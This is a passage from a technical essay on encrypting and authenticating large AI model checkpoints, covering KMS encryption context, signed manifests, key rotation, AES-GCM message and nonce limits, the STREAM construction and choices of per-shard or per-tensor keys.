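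The solution is to bind associated data to the wrapped key as well as to the shard. AWS KMS calls this data encryption context, which AWS's *Encryption context* defines as a set of non-secret pairs of names and values. For one shard of the running example, the context could be:

```
model       = demo-500b
checkpoint  = 120000
shard       = 017
```

The training server supplies these values when it requests a data key, and also binds them to the shard itself:

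```
wrapped key = Encrypt(root key, data key, context)
ciphertext  = Encrypt(data key, shard,    context)
```

A server loading shard 17 must submit the same context to unwrap the key. If the attacker has substituted shard 18's wrapped key, the contexts differ and the KMS returns an error. The contexts must match exactly, including case. If the training program writes "017" and the loading program writes "17", the checkpoint won't open until somebody corrects the mismatch.

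Binding the context at both levels matters most when several shards share a data key. The KMS then receives the same wrapped key for all of them and can't detect a swap, but checking the associated data for each ciphertext still can.

*A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, warns that an attacker who fully controls the context can swap the wrapped key and supply the context that goes with it. The loading server should therefore build the context from its own instructions, such as "load checkpoint 120000 of demo-500b", and never copy it from a file beside the ciphertext. AWS documentation similarly suggests storing only part of the file path and reconstructing the rest, so that decryption fails if somebody has moved or renamed the file.

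Encryption context does not stop an attacker who has permission to create data keys. Trail of Bits describes how such an attacker can request a new data key with the correct context, encrypt data of their choice and plant the result in storage. The KMS will unwrap the planted key without an error because it created that key. Permission to generate data keys should therefore be limited to training servers, since loading servers only need to unwrap them. Trail of Bits recommends withdrawing the permission to generate keys after initial setup. For a training run that saves checkpoints for months, the equivalent is to withdraw it when the run ends.

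Besides protecting integrity, the context can restrict access to keys. A key policy can require particular context values, so that the servers running a public model can't unwrap the keys of an unreleased one under the same root key. AWS also logs the context in plaintext, which helps investigators but makes it a bad place for the code name of a secret model. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault has a similar feature, accepting associated data with its AES-GCM encryption, according to an RSA Conference article.

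### Why the manifest needs a signature

Suppose the loading servers are configured to load the latest checkpoint rather than a specific one, and they read the manifest to find out which is the latest. An attacker with write access replaces the current manifest with last month's and leaves last month's shards where they are. The servers read "checkpoint 90000" from the manifest, build the matching context and unwrap genuine keys. All the encryption checks pass because the old checkpoint is authentic, so the servers load it instead of the one the developer meant to run.

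A signed manifest closes this gap when the servers also have an independent record of the current checkpoint number. The manifest lists the model name, the checkpoint number, every shard with a hash of its ciphertext, and the wrapped keys. A release process signs it with a private key that neither the storage service nor the loading servers hold. Each loading server verifies the signature, then checks that the checkpoint number is at least the minimum it received by another route, such as its deployment settings. This check is needed because last month's manifest also has a valid signature. Without the signature, an attacker could put a new number on an old manifest.

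The hashes catch some problems that the context misses. If a training job crashes while saving checkpoint 120000 and restarts, storage may contain two versions of shard 17 with the same context. A mix of shards from the two attempts would pass every decryption check, but only one version matches the hash in the manifest. Even an attacker who can generate data keys can't plant a shard without the signing key.

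Wrapping the data keys and encrypting the shards require only AES, but importing a root key, connecting to the KMS and signing the manifest usually rely on public-key cryptography. In December 2026 the NSA and two other US offices said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". NIST (2026) urged organizations to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

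### Encryption by the storage service or by the training job

The write path above is client-side encryption, because the training server encrypts the shard before uploading it. Most cloud storage also offers server-side encryption, in which the training server uploads plaintext weights over an encrypted connection, and the storage service requests a data key, encrypts the shard and stores it. When somebody later requests the shard, the service decrypts it and returns plaintext.

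Server-side encryption is much easier to use, because the developer changes a setting instead of writing cryptographic code, and every program that reads the files keeps working. It protects the data if someone steals the provider's disks. It offers less protection against an outsider with storage access, because the storage service decrypts the file for any read request it accepts. If the provider owns the key and uses it automatically, permission to read the file is enough to get the plaintext. If the customer manages the key, Amazon S3 also requires permission to use that key, so strangers can't read a file that someone has accidentally made public.

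AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* describes how this works for model weights. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, lets customers upload their own models and by default encrypts them with keys that AWS owns. Customers cannot manage these keys or audit their use, but they can add a second layer of encryption under their own key. Bedrock then receives a grant, which lets it generate and unwrap data keys under the customer's key. This primary grant lasts as long as the model is in use, while shorter grants cover single operations such as the import.

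The customer can end the arrangement at any time by revoking the grant, after which Bedrock can no longer decrypt the stored model. This doesn't protect the weights from Bedrock itself, which needs them in plaintext to run the model. Revocation also doesn't affect copies already made from decrypted weights.

With client-side encryption, the storage service never receives the plaintext or the data keys. To read the weights, an intruder there would also have to breach the KMS or a server that uses it. This separation makes the outsider's 200 stolen shards useless, and it is worth the extra work for a valuable model. It protects less against a cloud operator that runs the training servers, the KMS and the storage, because the operator could read the weights from a training server's memory.

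More can go wrong with client-side encryption. The developer has to keep the wrapped keys, produce identical encryption contexts in the training and loading code, and maintain the encryption library for as long as the checkpoints matter. AWS offers libraries for client-side encryption, but their file formats make it harder to change root keys. The command that moves a wrapped key from one root key to another can't decrypt the output of the AWS Encryption SDK or S3's client-side encryption, according to AWS's *ReEncrypt*. A developer who keeps the wrapped keys in a manifest, exactly as the KMS returned them, can use the command directly.

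### Rotating, rewrapping and re-encrypting

People use "key rotation" for three operations with very different effects. In the running example, they compare as follows:

| Operation | Data to process | After a root key leaks | After a data key leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the root key | None | Protects new checkpoints only | No help |
| Rewrap the 200 data keys | About 33 KB | Helps unless the thief has the old wrapped keys | No help |
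| Re-encrypt the weights under new data keys | 1 TB read and 1 TB written | Helps unless the thief has the old ciphertext, if the new data keys are under a new root key | Helps unless the thief has the old ciphertext |

Of the ways to rotate a wrapping key, automatic rotation in AWS KMS changes the least. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* explains that the service generates new key material, every 365 days by default, and uses it for new wrapping operations. It keeps all the old material to unwrap older keys, so the 200 wrapped keys of an existing checkpoint stay as they are. AWS states that rotation will not reduce the harm from a leaked data key.

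The traditional reason to rotate a key is that it weakens after encrypting too many messages. This hardly applies to a root key that wraps a few hundred data keys per checkpoint, especially as AWS wraps each one under a freshly derived key. AWS advises customers not to rotate unless a regulation, contract or company policy requires it, arguing that rotation adds no security benefit because the old key material still works.

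AWS's claim is a little too strong, because a thief who extracted this year's key material from an HSM could not use it to unwrap next year's data keys. But the claim holds for the more likely thief, who steals credentials and never obtains the key material. The KMS selects the correct key version for any caller it accepts, so that thief can unwrap data keys from every year.

Rewrapping re-encrypts the existing data keys under a new root key, with one ReEncrypt request for each. The plaintext data keys never reach the developer's machines. All 200 requests use less than one second's quota. Rewrapping is the right response when a root key leaks but the thief has not yet obtained the wrapped keys. Such a leak could happen if the developer imported the root key and somebody found the original copy. community.aws, a site for AWS developers, warns that customers are responsible for protecting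 such copies themselves. The developer also has to delete the old wrapped keys from storage and backups, because the leaked root key can still decrypt them.

An attacker could also misuse ReEncrypt, because it works across AWS accounts. With ReEncrypt permission on the developer's root key, the attacker could rewrap all 200 data keys under a root key in their own account. They could then unwrap the data keys at any time, and the developer could no longer revoke access. AWS's web console includes this permission by default in the policies it writes for new keys, but servers that only load models don't need it.

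When a data key itself has leaked, only re-encryption helps. The developer generates new data keys, decrypts the 1 TB checkpoint, encrypts it again with the new keys and deletes every copy of the old ciphertext. Re-encryption takes little computing. If 200 servers each take one 5 GB shard, a 25-gigabit connection moves a shard in 1.6 seconds each way. Finding the old copies in backups, in other regions and on researchers' machines is harder.

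None of the three operations helps against a thief who already has both the data key and the old ciphertext.

### Deleting a checkpoint by destroying its keys

Old copies are hard to find, which is also the best argument for deleting a checkpoint by destroying its key. If nobody can unwrap a data key, every copy of the ciphertext becomes unreadable at once, including those on forgotten backup tapes. A developer that saves a 7 TB checkpoint a hundred times during a training run can destroy the keys far more quickly than it can overwrite 700 TB on disks it doesn't own.

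The method works only if no usable copy of the data key survives. Deleting the wrapped keys from the main manifest achieves little if backups contain the same manifest, or if each shard's header contains its own wrapped key. Destroying the root key is surer because it makes all the wrapped copies useless, wherever they are stored, but it also destroys access to everything else under that root key. A developer who expects to delete models separately should give each one its own root key, or add an intermediate key for each checkpoint and store it where it can be reliably deleted.

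Rotating a key doesn't let a customer make last year's checkpoints unreadable by destroying last year's key version, because AWS KMS retains every version of a key it generated until the customer deletes the whole key. Customers can delete single versions of imported key material, but AWS notes that the entire KMS key then becomes unusable. Anyone who kept the original material can also undo the deletion by importing it again, or can unwrap the old checkpoints' data keys in a compatible system that holds the key.

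Destroying the root key has no effect on plaintext, so the 1,250 servers would keep running the model from memory until each one restarted and failed to load it.

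## Authenticated encryption for files of hundreds of gigabytes

Once the KMS has returned a data key, the training server must encrypt 5 GB of weights with it. Most encryption libraries offer a function that encrypts a whole message at once. This works well for messages of a few kilobytes, but very large files cause two problems. Many checkpoints exceed the standard cipher's maximum message length, and a program that decrypts a message can't verify any of it until it has processed all of it.

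### How AES-GCM encrypts a shard

The usual choice is AES in Galois/Counter Mode (AES-GCM). *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) specifies this mode for NIST. AES alone encrypts a single 16-byte block, so GCM uses it to generate a sequence of pseudorandom blocks and combines them with the plaintext by XOR. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and outputs 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR again with the same blocks restores the plaintext.

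With the usual 12-byte nonce, the calculation under a data key K is:

```
ciphertext block i = plaintext block i XOR AES(K, nonce ‖ i+1)
H                  = AES(K, 0)
tag                = GHASH(H, associated data, ciphertext) XOR AES(K, nonce ‖ 1)
```

GHASH treats the blocks of associated data and ciphertext as coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at the secret point H. If an attacker changes a block, the result changes in a way that nobody can predict without H. No pseudorandom keystream block depends on an earlier one, so a processor can compute many at once.

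The number after the nonce is a 32-bit counter, and it limits the length of a message. It has 2^32 possible values. The tag takes the value 1, the data starts at 2, and GCM stops before the counter returns to 0. That leaves 2^32 − 2 blocks of 128 bits for the data:

(2^32 − 2) × 128 = 2^39 − 256 bits

GCM can encrypt at most 68.7 GB (64 GiB less 32 bytes) in a single message. As a single file, the 1 TB checkpoint has 62.5 billion blocks, about 14.6 times the limit. A library that let the counter wrap around would use each pseudorandom block 14 or 15 times in the same file.

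A 5 GB shard is only 7 percent of the maximum length. The 7 TB training checkpoint also fits if the developer splits it into 200 shards of 35 GB, but 100 shards of 70 GB would each be slightly too long. Switching to ChaCha20-Poly1305, the main alternative to AES-GCM, raises the maximum to about 256 GiB because its blocks are four times as long, but the 1 TB file still exceeds that.

### What a repeated nonce reveals

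Suppose a training job numbers its nonces from zero, crashes while saving a checkpoint, and restarts from zero with the same data key. It then encrypts two versions of shard 17 with identical pseudorandom blocks, which cancel out when an attacker combines the ciphertexts:

ciphertext 1 XOR ciphertext 2 = plaintext 1 XOR plaintext 2

If two files are encrypted with the same key and nonce, anyone who has both ciphertexts and one plaintext can compute the other plaintext. Model weights are unusually exposed to this attack because developers sometimes publish one version of a model and keep a later one secret.

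The two tags also leak information because both contain the same mask, AES(K, nonce ‖ 1). Combining them cancels the mask and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown. Dworkin warns that an attacker will probably be able to find H, and can then compute a valid tag for any ciphertext under that nonce. If the attacker also knows the original weights, they can replace them with weights of their choice. Keeping nonces unique is therefore "almost as important as the secrecy of the key".

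Dworkin allows two ways to choose nonces. A program can combine a machine identifier with a counter, which prevents repeats as long as the counter survives crashes and power cuts. Or it can choose random 96-bit nonces, but then one key may encrypt at most 2^32 messages. The chance that two of q such nonces match is about q^2 / 2^97. For 2^32 messages that is about 2^-33, half of Dworkin's limit of 2^-32.

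If each shard is encrypted as one message, the limit of 2^32 messages is enough for 21 million checkpoints. If developers instead encrypt the checkpoint in 1 MiB pieces, each with its own random nonce, they reach the limit after about 4,500 checkpoints. Using a new data key for every file, including every retry after a crash, avoids both the limit and the restart problem.

### How much data one key can encrypt

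Even when every nonce is unique, AES-GCM gets slightly weaker as one key encrypts more data. AES under a fixed key never maps two different inputs to the same output, so its pseudorandom output blocks never repeat. Truly random blocks would occasionally repeat, just as two people in a small group often share a birthday. An attacker who sees enough data could notice that the repeats are missing.

Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, collect the formulas for this effect in a draft for an internet research group on cryptography. For one key, the attacker's advantage in telling AES-GCM's output from random data is at most

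(s + q + 1)^2 / 2^129

where s is the total number of blocks and q the number of messages. The 1 TB checkpoint has about 2^36 blocks, and q is too small to matter, so the bound is (2^36)^2 / 2^129 = 2^-57. A thousand such checkpoints under one key have about 2^46 blocks, which gives 2^-37, or less than one in 100 billion.

Whether 2^-37 is acceptable depends on the target, and the published targets differ enormously:

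| Limit | Data allowed | Number of 1 TB checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of one GCM message | 68.7 GB | 0.07 |
| Advantage below 2^-60, the target in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic | 389 GB per key | 0.4 |
| Advantage below 2^-50, an example from Günther and colleagues | 12.4 TB per key | 12 |
| 2^59 blocks, required by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency | 9.2 million TB per key | 9.2 million |
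| 2^64 blocks, suggested by Dworkin | 295 million TB per key | 295 million |

Message length is the binding limit in every row. If a developer splits the checkpoint into shards to satisfy it, most of the volume limits are easy to meet.

The strict TLS target would rule out encrypting even one whole checkpoint under a single key, but it is hard to justify for stored weights. Ericsson's *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025) converts the missing repeats into an upper limit on what an attacker can learn, which is σ^2 / (2^128 × ln 4) bits after σ blocks. That is about 10^-17 bits for the 1 TB checkpoint and about 0.0007 bits even at the ANSSI limit. Ericsson considers the ANSSI limit well balanced and the TLS one unnecessarily strict.

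The formula from Günther and colleagues covers a single key. For many independent keys, they give a general upper bound: the single-key advantage multiplied by the number of keys. If each of the 200 shards has its own key, each contributes about 2^-72.6 to the bound, for a total of about 2^-65. Splitting the checkpoint among keys lowers the total risk because the single-key bound grows with the square of the amount of data.

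Longer messages are also easier to forge under GCM. A random guess at a 16-byte tag succeeds with probability 2^-128, but Dworkin describes an attack that raises the odds in proportion to the number of blocks, to about 2^-100 per attempt for a 5 GB message and 2^-112 for 1 MiB. Neither is a practical threat to a checkpoint as long as the loading program stops after a few failed tag checks.

### Using weights before the tag has been checked

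The tag depends on every block of the ciphertext, so a server that decrypts a shard in one piece has to process all 5 GB before it can detect tampering. Until then, any of the plaintext in memory may come from ciphertext that an attacker altered.

Counter mode makes such changes easy, because flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte format for weights, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3 × 10^36. An attacker with write access to storage could do this without any key, and a readable file header would show where each layer begins. The tag check would catch the change, but too late if the server had already started using the weights.

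A loading program can hold the whole plaintext in memory until it has verified the tag. This is practical for a 5 GB shard on a server whose memory will soon contain 1 TB of weights, but much harder for a 60 GB message on a smaller machine. Waiting also delays the transfer to the accelerators. The program can instead read the ciphertext twice, first to check the tag and then to decrypt. This takes more time and is safe only if nobody can change the file between the two passes. With either method, a program that needs one 100 MB tensor must still read the entire shard.

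Hoang, Reyhanitabar and colleagues (2018), in *Online Authenticated-Encryption and its Nonce-Reuse Misuse-Resistance*, object to definitions of streaming encryption that ignore whether the recipient must store the entire ciphertext before releasing any plaintext. They question the value of encrypting data as it arrives under that requirement. Their solution gives each piece of the message its own tag.

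### The STREAM construction

Cutting a file into segments and encrypting each one separately isn't enough, because an attacker could rearrange or remove segments whose tags are all valid. Hoang, Reyhanitabar, Rogaway and Vizár first presented a simple remedy, called STREAM, in 2015. It builds each segment's nonce from a value N for the whole file, the segment's number, and a flag that is 1 for the last segment and 0 for the others:

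```
C1 = Encrypt(K, N ‖ 1 ‖ 0, M1)
C2 = Encrypt(K, N ‖ 2 ‖ 0, M2)
...
Cm = Encrypt(K, N ‖ m ‖ 1, Mm)
```

The file has to store N only once, since the reading program can work out the rest of each nonce from the segment's position. A segment in the wrong place then fails its tag check:

| What the attacker does | Why decryption fails |
|---|---|
| Swaps segments 5 and 6 | The program decrypts each with the other's number |
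| Replaces segment 6 with a copy of segment 5 | The program uses number 6, but the writer used 5 |
| Deletes segment 5 from the middle | Every later segment has the wrong number |
| Cuts the file off after segment 5 | The program expects flag 1 at the end, but segment 5 has flag 0 |
| Adds segments after the last one | The old last segment has flag 1, but the program now expects 0 |
| Inserts a segment from another file | The two files have different values of N |

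Hoang and colleagues prove that any attack on STREAM can be turned into an attack on the underlying cipher with at least the same chance of success and about the same amount of work. The proof requires that N never repeat under one key. If a program reuses N, every segment at the same position reuses a nonce, and the damage is as bad as nonce reuse in plain GCM.

The 1 TB checkpoint divides into about 954,000 segments of 1 MiB. Their 16-byte tags take up about 15 MB, or 0.0015 percent of the checkpoint. If each shard is a separate stream, it has 4,769 segments and 76 KB of tags. A server can check one segment and pass it to an accelerator while the next is still arriving, so it needs only a few megabytes of buffer.

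Segments of 4 KiB would need an even smaller buffer, but the tags would grow to 3.9 GB. The bigger segments suit weights better because weights are large and programs mostly read them in order.

Truncation is the only change that a program reading from the beginning may discover late, because all the segments before the cut are authentic. A loading server can copy verified segments to its accelerators immediately, but it shouldn't start answering users until it has checked the last segment of every shard. STREAM also doesn't detect when someone replaces an entire file with an older one, so that check relies on the encryption context and signed manifest described earlier.

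### Google Tink and other deployed designs

Google's open-source cryptography library, Tink, includes a version of STREAM that uses AES-GCM, which has a 12-byte nonce. Hoang and Shen (2020), in *Security of Streaming Encryption in Google's Tink Library*, explain that Tink uses 4 of those bytes for the segment number and 1 for the flag, leaving only 7 for N. Random 7-byte values would begin to repeat after a few hundred million files, and the chance of a repeat becomes uncomfortably high long before that. Counters would avoid repeats, but busy servers that share a key would have to coordinate them.

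Tink solves the problem by deriving a new key for each file. It picks a 16-byte random salt and a 7-byte random prefix, computes the file key from the main key and the salt, and runs STREAM under the file key with the prefix as N. Repeating a prefix is safe unless the salt repeats too.

Hoang and Shen proved this design secure, even against an attacker who targets many users at once, but found it sensitive to faulty random numbers. For example, a constant prefix would weaken its security even if the salt were random. They proposed two variants that need only unique values, not random ones, and recommended that Tink adopt one.

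Their proof also covers random access, which the original analysis of STREAM did not. Google's *WIRE FORMAT* describes a first segment that is slightly shorter than the rest to make room for the header, so every later segment starts at a multiple of the segment size. To read a 100 MB tensor from the middle of a shard, a program fetches about 96 segments instead of 4,769. It can authenticate those segments without checking the others, but it can't detect whether someone has cut off the end of the file.

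Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)* recommends 1 MB segments with a 128-bit key for most purposes. A developer following RAND's SL2 benchmark of at least 256 bits should choose the 256-bit version instead. Google gives two different maximum file sizes, 2^64 bytes and 2^51 bytes, but the 4-byte segment number limits a file to 2^32 segments. At just under 1 MiB each, these hold almost 2^52 bytes, or 4.5 million GB. Changing any part of a file means re-encrypting all of it, but developers rarely edit checkpoints after saving them.

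Other tools make different choices:

| Design | Segment size | Key for each file | Random access | Overhead for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Tink (AES-GCM) | 1 MiB or 4 KiB | Derived from the main key and a random salt | Yes | 15 MB or 3.9 GB |
| AWS Encryption SDK | 4 KiB by default, adjustable | Derived from a data key | No, reads segments in order | 7.8 GB at 4 KiB |
| age, a file encryption tool | 64 KiB | Derived from a random file key | Yes, the format allows it | 244 MB |
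| libsodium's "secretstream" | Chosen by the program | Derived from the main key and a random header | No, each segment depends on earlier ones | 16 MB at 1 MiB |

The AWS library calls its segments frames and stores a sequence number and nonce with each one, which doubles the overhead. Its small default frame size suits short messages, so a developer encrypting checkpoints should raise it. age and libsodium use ChaCha20 instead of AES. age's file keys have only 128 bits, so a strict reading of SL2 would exclude age.

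For the running example, Tink's format fits best if servers load single tensors. If they always read whole shards in order, any of the four formats would work, and the developer can choose based on which library supports its programming languages.

For FIPS-validated encryption, Dworkin requires the validated module to generate its own GCM nonces, to stop outsiders from influencing them. A program that builds STREAM nonces itself and passes them to a validated library may therefore fall outside the library's certificate.

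### Why disk encryption is not enough

Many server disks and cloud storage volumes already use AES encryption in a mode called XTS. XTS encrypts each 16-byte block using a value that depends on the block's position on the disk, and the ciphertext is the same length as the plaintext. Disks need the lengths to match because the operating system must be able to overwrite any sector at any time, and ordinary sectors have no spare room for authentication tags.

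XTS has no authentication tags, so it can't detect tampering. If an attacker changes a block, it decrypts to 16 bytes of noise, or eight garbled weights in the running example, and the disk reports no error. The attacker can also restore an older ciphertext of the same sector, which decrypts correctly to the old weights, but can't flip chosen plaintext bits as in counter mode. XTS uses no fresh nonce for each write, so someone who copies the encrypted disk before and after a training step can see which groups of eight weights changed.

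XTS protects the weights if someone steals a powered-off disk, as it was designed to. It makes sense as an additional layer on loading servers that cache shards locally. As with server-side encryption, though, any program allowed to read the file receives plaintext. A checkpoint that travels through object storage, backups and other networks needs its own authenticated encryption.

### Longer nonces and protection against reuse

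The 2^32 limit on random nonces mostly affects organizations whose many servers encrypt under one key. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops called it a significant problem. It names three proposals that, like Tink, derive a new key from a random value and then use AES-GCM unchanged. Ericsson compared them:

| Proposal | Random bytes used to derive the key | GCM nonce | Extra AES operations per message |
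|---|---|---|---|
| AES-XGCM | 16 | 12 random bytes | 2 to 3 |
| XAES-256-GCM | 12 | 12 random bytes | 2 to 3 |
| DNDK-GCM | 24 | Fixed | 6 |

The extra work is noticeable for short messages, but a 1 MiB segment already takes 65,536 AES operations to encrypt, so six more add less than 0.01 percent. With XAES-256-GCM, 2^64 messages under one key would have about a 2^-65 chance of repeating both the derived key and the nonce.

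Ericsson wants NIST to forbid random nonces under a fixed key and to standardize a general method of this kind. It argues that nonce collisions are far more damaging than the missing repeats that theorists usually count. In an example with messages of about 69 GB, a single collision could expose up to 2^40 bits of plaintext and let the attacker forge messages, while missing repeats could reveal 0.0007 of a bit for about the same effort. The argument is persuasive for shared, long-lived keys, but a fresh data key for each shard already avoids the problem.

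Another approach, AES-GCM-SIV, limits the damage from repeated nonces. It computes its tag from the plaintext first and then uses the tag to encrypt. If a nonce repeats, an attacker learns only whether the two messages were identical. The IRTF, a research body for internet protocols, recommends it wherever a program can't guarantee unique nonces. Encryption has to read the message twice and runs at about two-thirds the speed of AES-GCM, while decryption is within 5 percent of AES-GCM's speed.

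Hoang and colleagues show why some such overhead is unavoidable. Full protection against nonce reuse requires every bit of ciphertext to depend on every bit of plaintext, so the program can't output any ciphertext until it has read the whole message. That would be awkward for a 5 GB shard but easy for a 1 MiB segment. However, protecting segments separately is weaker than protecting the whole file, because if two versions of a shard share a key and nonces, an attacker can see which of their segments are identical.

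### One ciphertext that opens under two keys

Someone who knows two keys can construct a GCM ciphertext and tag that decrypt without error under both keys, to different plaintexts. A cipher that prevents this is called key-committing.

An insider who is allowed to create checkpoints could use this to prepare a shard that decrypts to a harmless model under a safety reviewer's key and to a different model under the loading servers' key. An outsider with no keys could not. The reviewer and the servers would have the same ciphertext, so comparing hashes would not reveal the difference. Choosing the plaintext at one position under the first key determines the plaintext there under the second, which is usually noise, so the insider would have to hide each model in parts of the file that are unused when the other is loaded. This is easier with file formats that tolerate unused regions.

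The signed manifest lists one wrapped key per shard, so it already blocks most of this if the reviewer and the servers use the same manifest. A developer can close the remaining gap by adding a hash of each data key to the manifest and having every program check the unwrapped key against that hash before decrypting. The hash doesn't help anyone guess a random 32-byte key. Recent versions of the AWS Encryption SDK include a similar check by default, and DNDK-GCM offers one as an option. Ericsson considers key commitment useful for specific applications but would leave it to a future type of cipher.

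### NIST's revision of the GCM standard

NIST SP 800-38D (Dworkin, 2007) still specifies AES-GCM, but NIST has been preparing to replace it since 2023. NIST decided to remove tags shorter than 96 bits and to clarify the rules for nonces. Neither change affects a checkpoint with 128-bit tags. In 2025, NIST called for comments on broader questions about random nonces and nonce reuse. To address reuse, it plans a separate "accordion" mode, which it also expects to allow larger messages.

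NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (June 2026) proposed a wider variant called wGCM, but there was still no draft of the new standard. wGCM would use a version of AES with 32-byte blocks, 24-byte nonces and a 64-bit block counter. NIST suggested a limit of 2^64 messages per key, at which the chance of a repeated random nonce would be about 2^-64. NIST also asked how long the tags should be and which hash function should produce them.

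Ericsson had already objected to extending GCM in this way. Forgery becomes easier as messages get longer, so a larger block counter would weaken the tags unless NIST also changed how wGCM computes them. Ericsson proposed a modified mode, GCM-SST, whose tags stay strong even after an attacker succeeds with one forgery.

A 64-bit counter would remove the length limit for any plausible checkpoint, so the 1 TB file could be encrypted as a single message. But the loading server would then have to process the whole terabyte before it could verify any of the weights, so developers would still need to divide the file into segments.

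## One key per tensor, shard, file or checkpoint

After dividing a checkpoint into authenticated segments, a developer has to decide how many segments share a data key. One key could cover the whole checkpoint, or each shard, file or tensor could have its own.

In the running example each shard is one file, so one key per shard is the same as one key per file. The two differ for training checkpoints. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at ByteDance in which each training worker (a process that usually runs one accelerator) writes its part of the weights to one file, its part of the optimizer state to a second, and some smaller items to a third. If 200 workers saved the 7 TB training checkpoint this way, it would have 600 files. The table uses this case for its "file" row. It also assumes that the model has 1,300 tensors, which is plausible for its size.

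| One data key for each | Data keys | Wrapped keys take up | Key needed to read one tensor | Keys for 200 parallel readers | One leaked key opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 1 | 167 bytes | The key to everything | The same one for all | 1 TB |
| Shard | 200 | 33 KB | The key to 5 GB | 1 each | 5 GB |
| File, in the training checkpoint | 600 | 100 KB | The key to 5 GB | 3 each | 5 GB of weights or 30 GB of optimizer state |
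| Tensor | 1,300 | 217 KB | The key to that tensor | 6 or 7 each | 0.8 GB on average |

Using one key per file protects the weights less than the "file" row suggests, because the optimizer state includes a copy of them at 4 bytes per weight. A thief who can decrypt the optimizer files doesn't need the weight files.

The reason to prefer fewer keys is to limit the number of KMS requests, because every loading server needs every key. The space saved in metadata is too small to matter. Some models store many "expert" layers as separate tensors and have tens of thousands of them, but even 50,000 wrapped keys would take up only about 8 MB.

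Partial loading and parallel reads require small segments, but one key per checkpoint is enough. A program with that key can fetch and check only the segments that contain one tensor, and 200 threads can decrypt 200 shards with copies of it. Using separate keys only limits what else a reader could decrypt.

### When separate keys limit a theft

The usual reason for using many keys is to limit what one leaked key exposes, but thieves seldom get just one. In the running example, a single shard key decrypts 0.5 percent of the model, which is useless alone. But every server loads all 200 shards, so its role, the identity under which it calls the KMS, is allowed to unwrap all 200 keys. An attacker who steals that role can get the whole checkpoint with 200 requests instead of one. An intruder on the server can wait for it to unwrap the keys, or copy the plaintext directly.

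Separate keys limit the damage from mistakes. If a program writes a data key into an error log, or a restarted job repeats a nonce, only one shard is affected. This is a good reason not to encrypt everything under one key, but separate keys offer little protection against a thief who holds the loading role.

To limit a theft, the developer must allow different identities to unwrap different keys. Access is easiest to split by model, and a key policy can enforce the split through the encryption context. Access can also be split by training stage, because the machines that do the initial training do not need the finished model, although later stages do need the checkpoint they start from.

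Adapters are another good case for separate keys. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customizes a shared base model, often for one customer. If each customer's adapter has its own key and runs on servers with their own access role, an attacker who takes over one customer's servers can't decrypt another customer's adapter. If the same servers run all the adapters, separate keys add little protection.

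Using separate keys for each site is useful when the sites run different models, but if they run the same model, a breach at any site exposes it. The developer can still wrap one data key separately for each site, so that it can cut off one site without re-encrypting anything. IETF's *SAFE* (2026), a draft file format that was due to expire in September, supports this by storing a separately wrapped copy of the same key for each recipient. But anyone who has already stolen the data key from one site can use it to decrypt the ciphertext from every site.

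Per-shard keys could also limit a theft if no single server loaded the whole model. Suppose four servers ran it together, each with a quarter of the layers and a role that could unwrap only 50 keys. An intruder on one server would get only that quarter, or 250 GB. The developer would have to maintain four roles and keep each shard assigned to the same kind of server.

### Reading a checkpoint on a different layout of machines

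That assignment changes often during training. Training software splits a model by giving accelerators different layers, different slices of the same matrix, or both. A checkpoint's files follow the layout in use when they were saved. If the checkpoint is loaded under a different layout, each worker has to collect its part from several old files, which engineers call resharding.

Wan and colleagues counted 34,794 cases in six months on ByteDance's platform in which a job loaded a checkpoint into a different layout from the one it was saved in. Of these, 19,844 were evaluation jobs, 13,080 came from moving a model to a new training stage, and 1,870 came from resuming initial training, for example after engineers had removed a faulty machine.

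ByteDance previously ran a separate job that downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a second version. The job took an average of 31 minutes before a training restart and 10 minutes before an evaluation. With encrypted checkpoints, such a job would put every data key and all the plaintext on more machines and leave another encrypted copy to track and eventually delete.

ByteCheckpoint avoids the second version by resharding as it loads. A metadata file records each saved piece's tensor name, position in the full tensor, and byte range in a storage file. Each new worker reads only the pieces that overlap its own part.

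Per-shard keys make it harder to load a checkpoint on a different number of workers. Suppose eight workers each saved an equal slice of every matrix, and six workers now load them. Each new slice is a third larger than an old one and overlaps two of them, so the six workers need 12 unwraps in total, compared with 8 for the original layout. A worker whose role can unwrap only one shard's key can't load its new slice. Developers will probably respond by letting every worker unwrap every key, which removes the separation that the keys were meant to provide.

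A tensor keeps its name and full shape in every layout, so per-tensor keys suit resharding better. They complicate saving, though, because when eight workers write slices of the same tensor, they have to share its key without repeating a nonce. Giving each slice its own key solves this, but 1,300 tensors split into eight slices each would need 10,400 keys.

PyTorch, the most common training software, already handles such pieces individually. Its *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.filesystem* includes an experimental hook that can transform each piece as PyTorch writes it. PyTorch has demonstrated the hook with compression, which made checkpoints 22 percent smaller, and a developer could use it for encryption. However, the hook doesn't process the metadata file, which contains the tensor names, or the weights when PyTorch saves them as Safetensors files. Anyone who adds encryption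 this way should check the saved files for plaintext.

Per-file keys are still reasonable for checkpoints that will be loaded with the model split the same way as when they were saved. NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package* defaults to a format that requires the same split for optimizer state, because it is faster to save and load. Changing the split requires a slower format.

### Random keys or keys derived from one parent

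A program doesn't have to store 10,400 wrapped keys. It can request one random checkpoint key from the KMS and calculate the others:

```
piece key = HMAC-SHA-256(checkpoint key, tensor name ‖ position ‖ salt)
```

AWS uses the same keyed hash below its root keys. The program chooses a random salt for each save and stores it in the manifest. Without the salt, a job that crashed and saved the checkpoint again under the same checkpoint key would derive the same piece keys and might repeat nonces.

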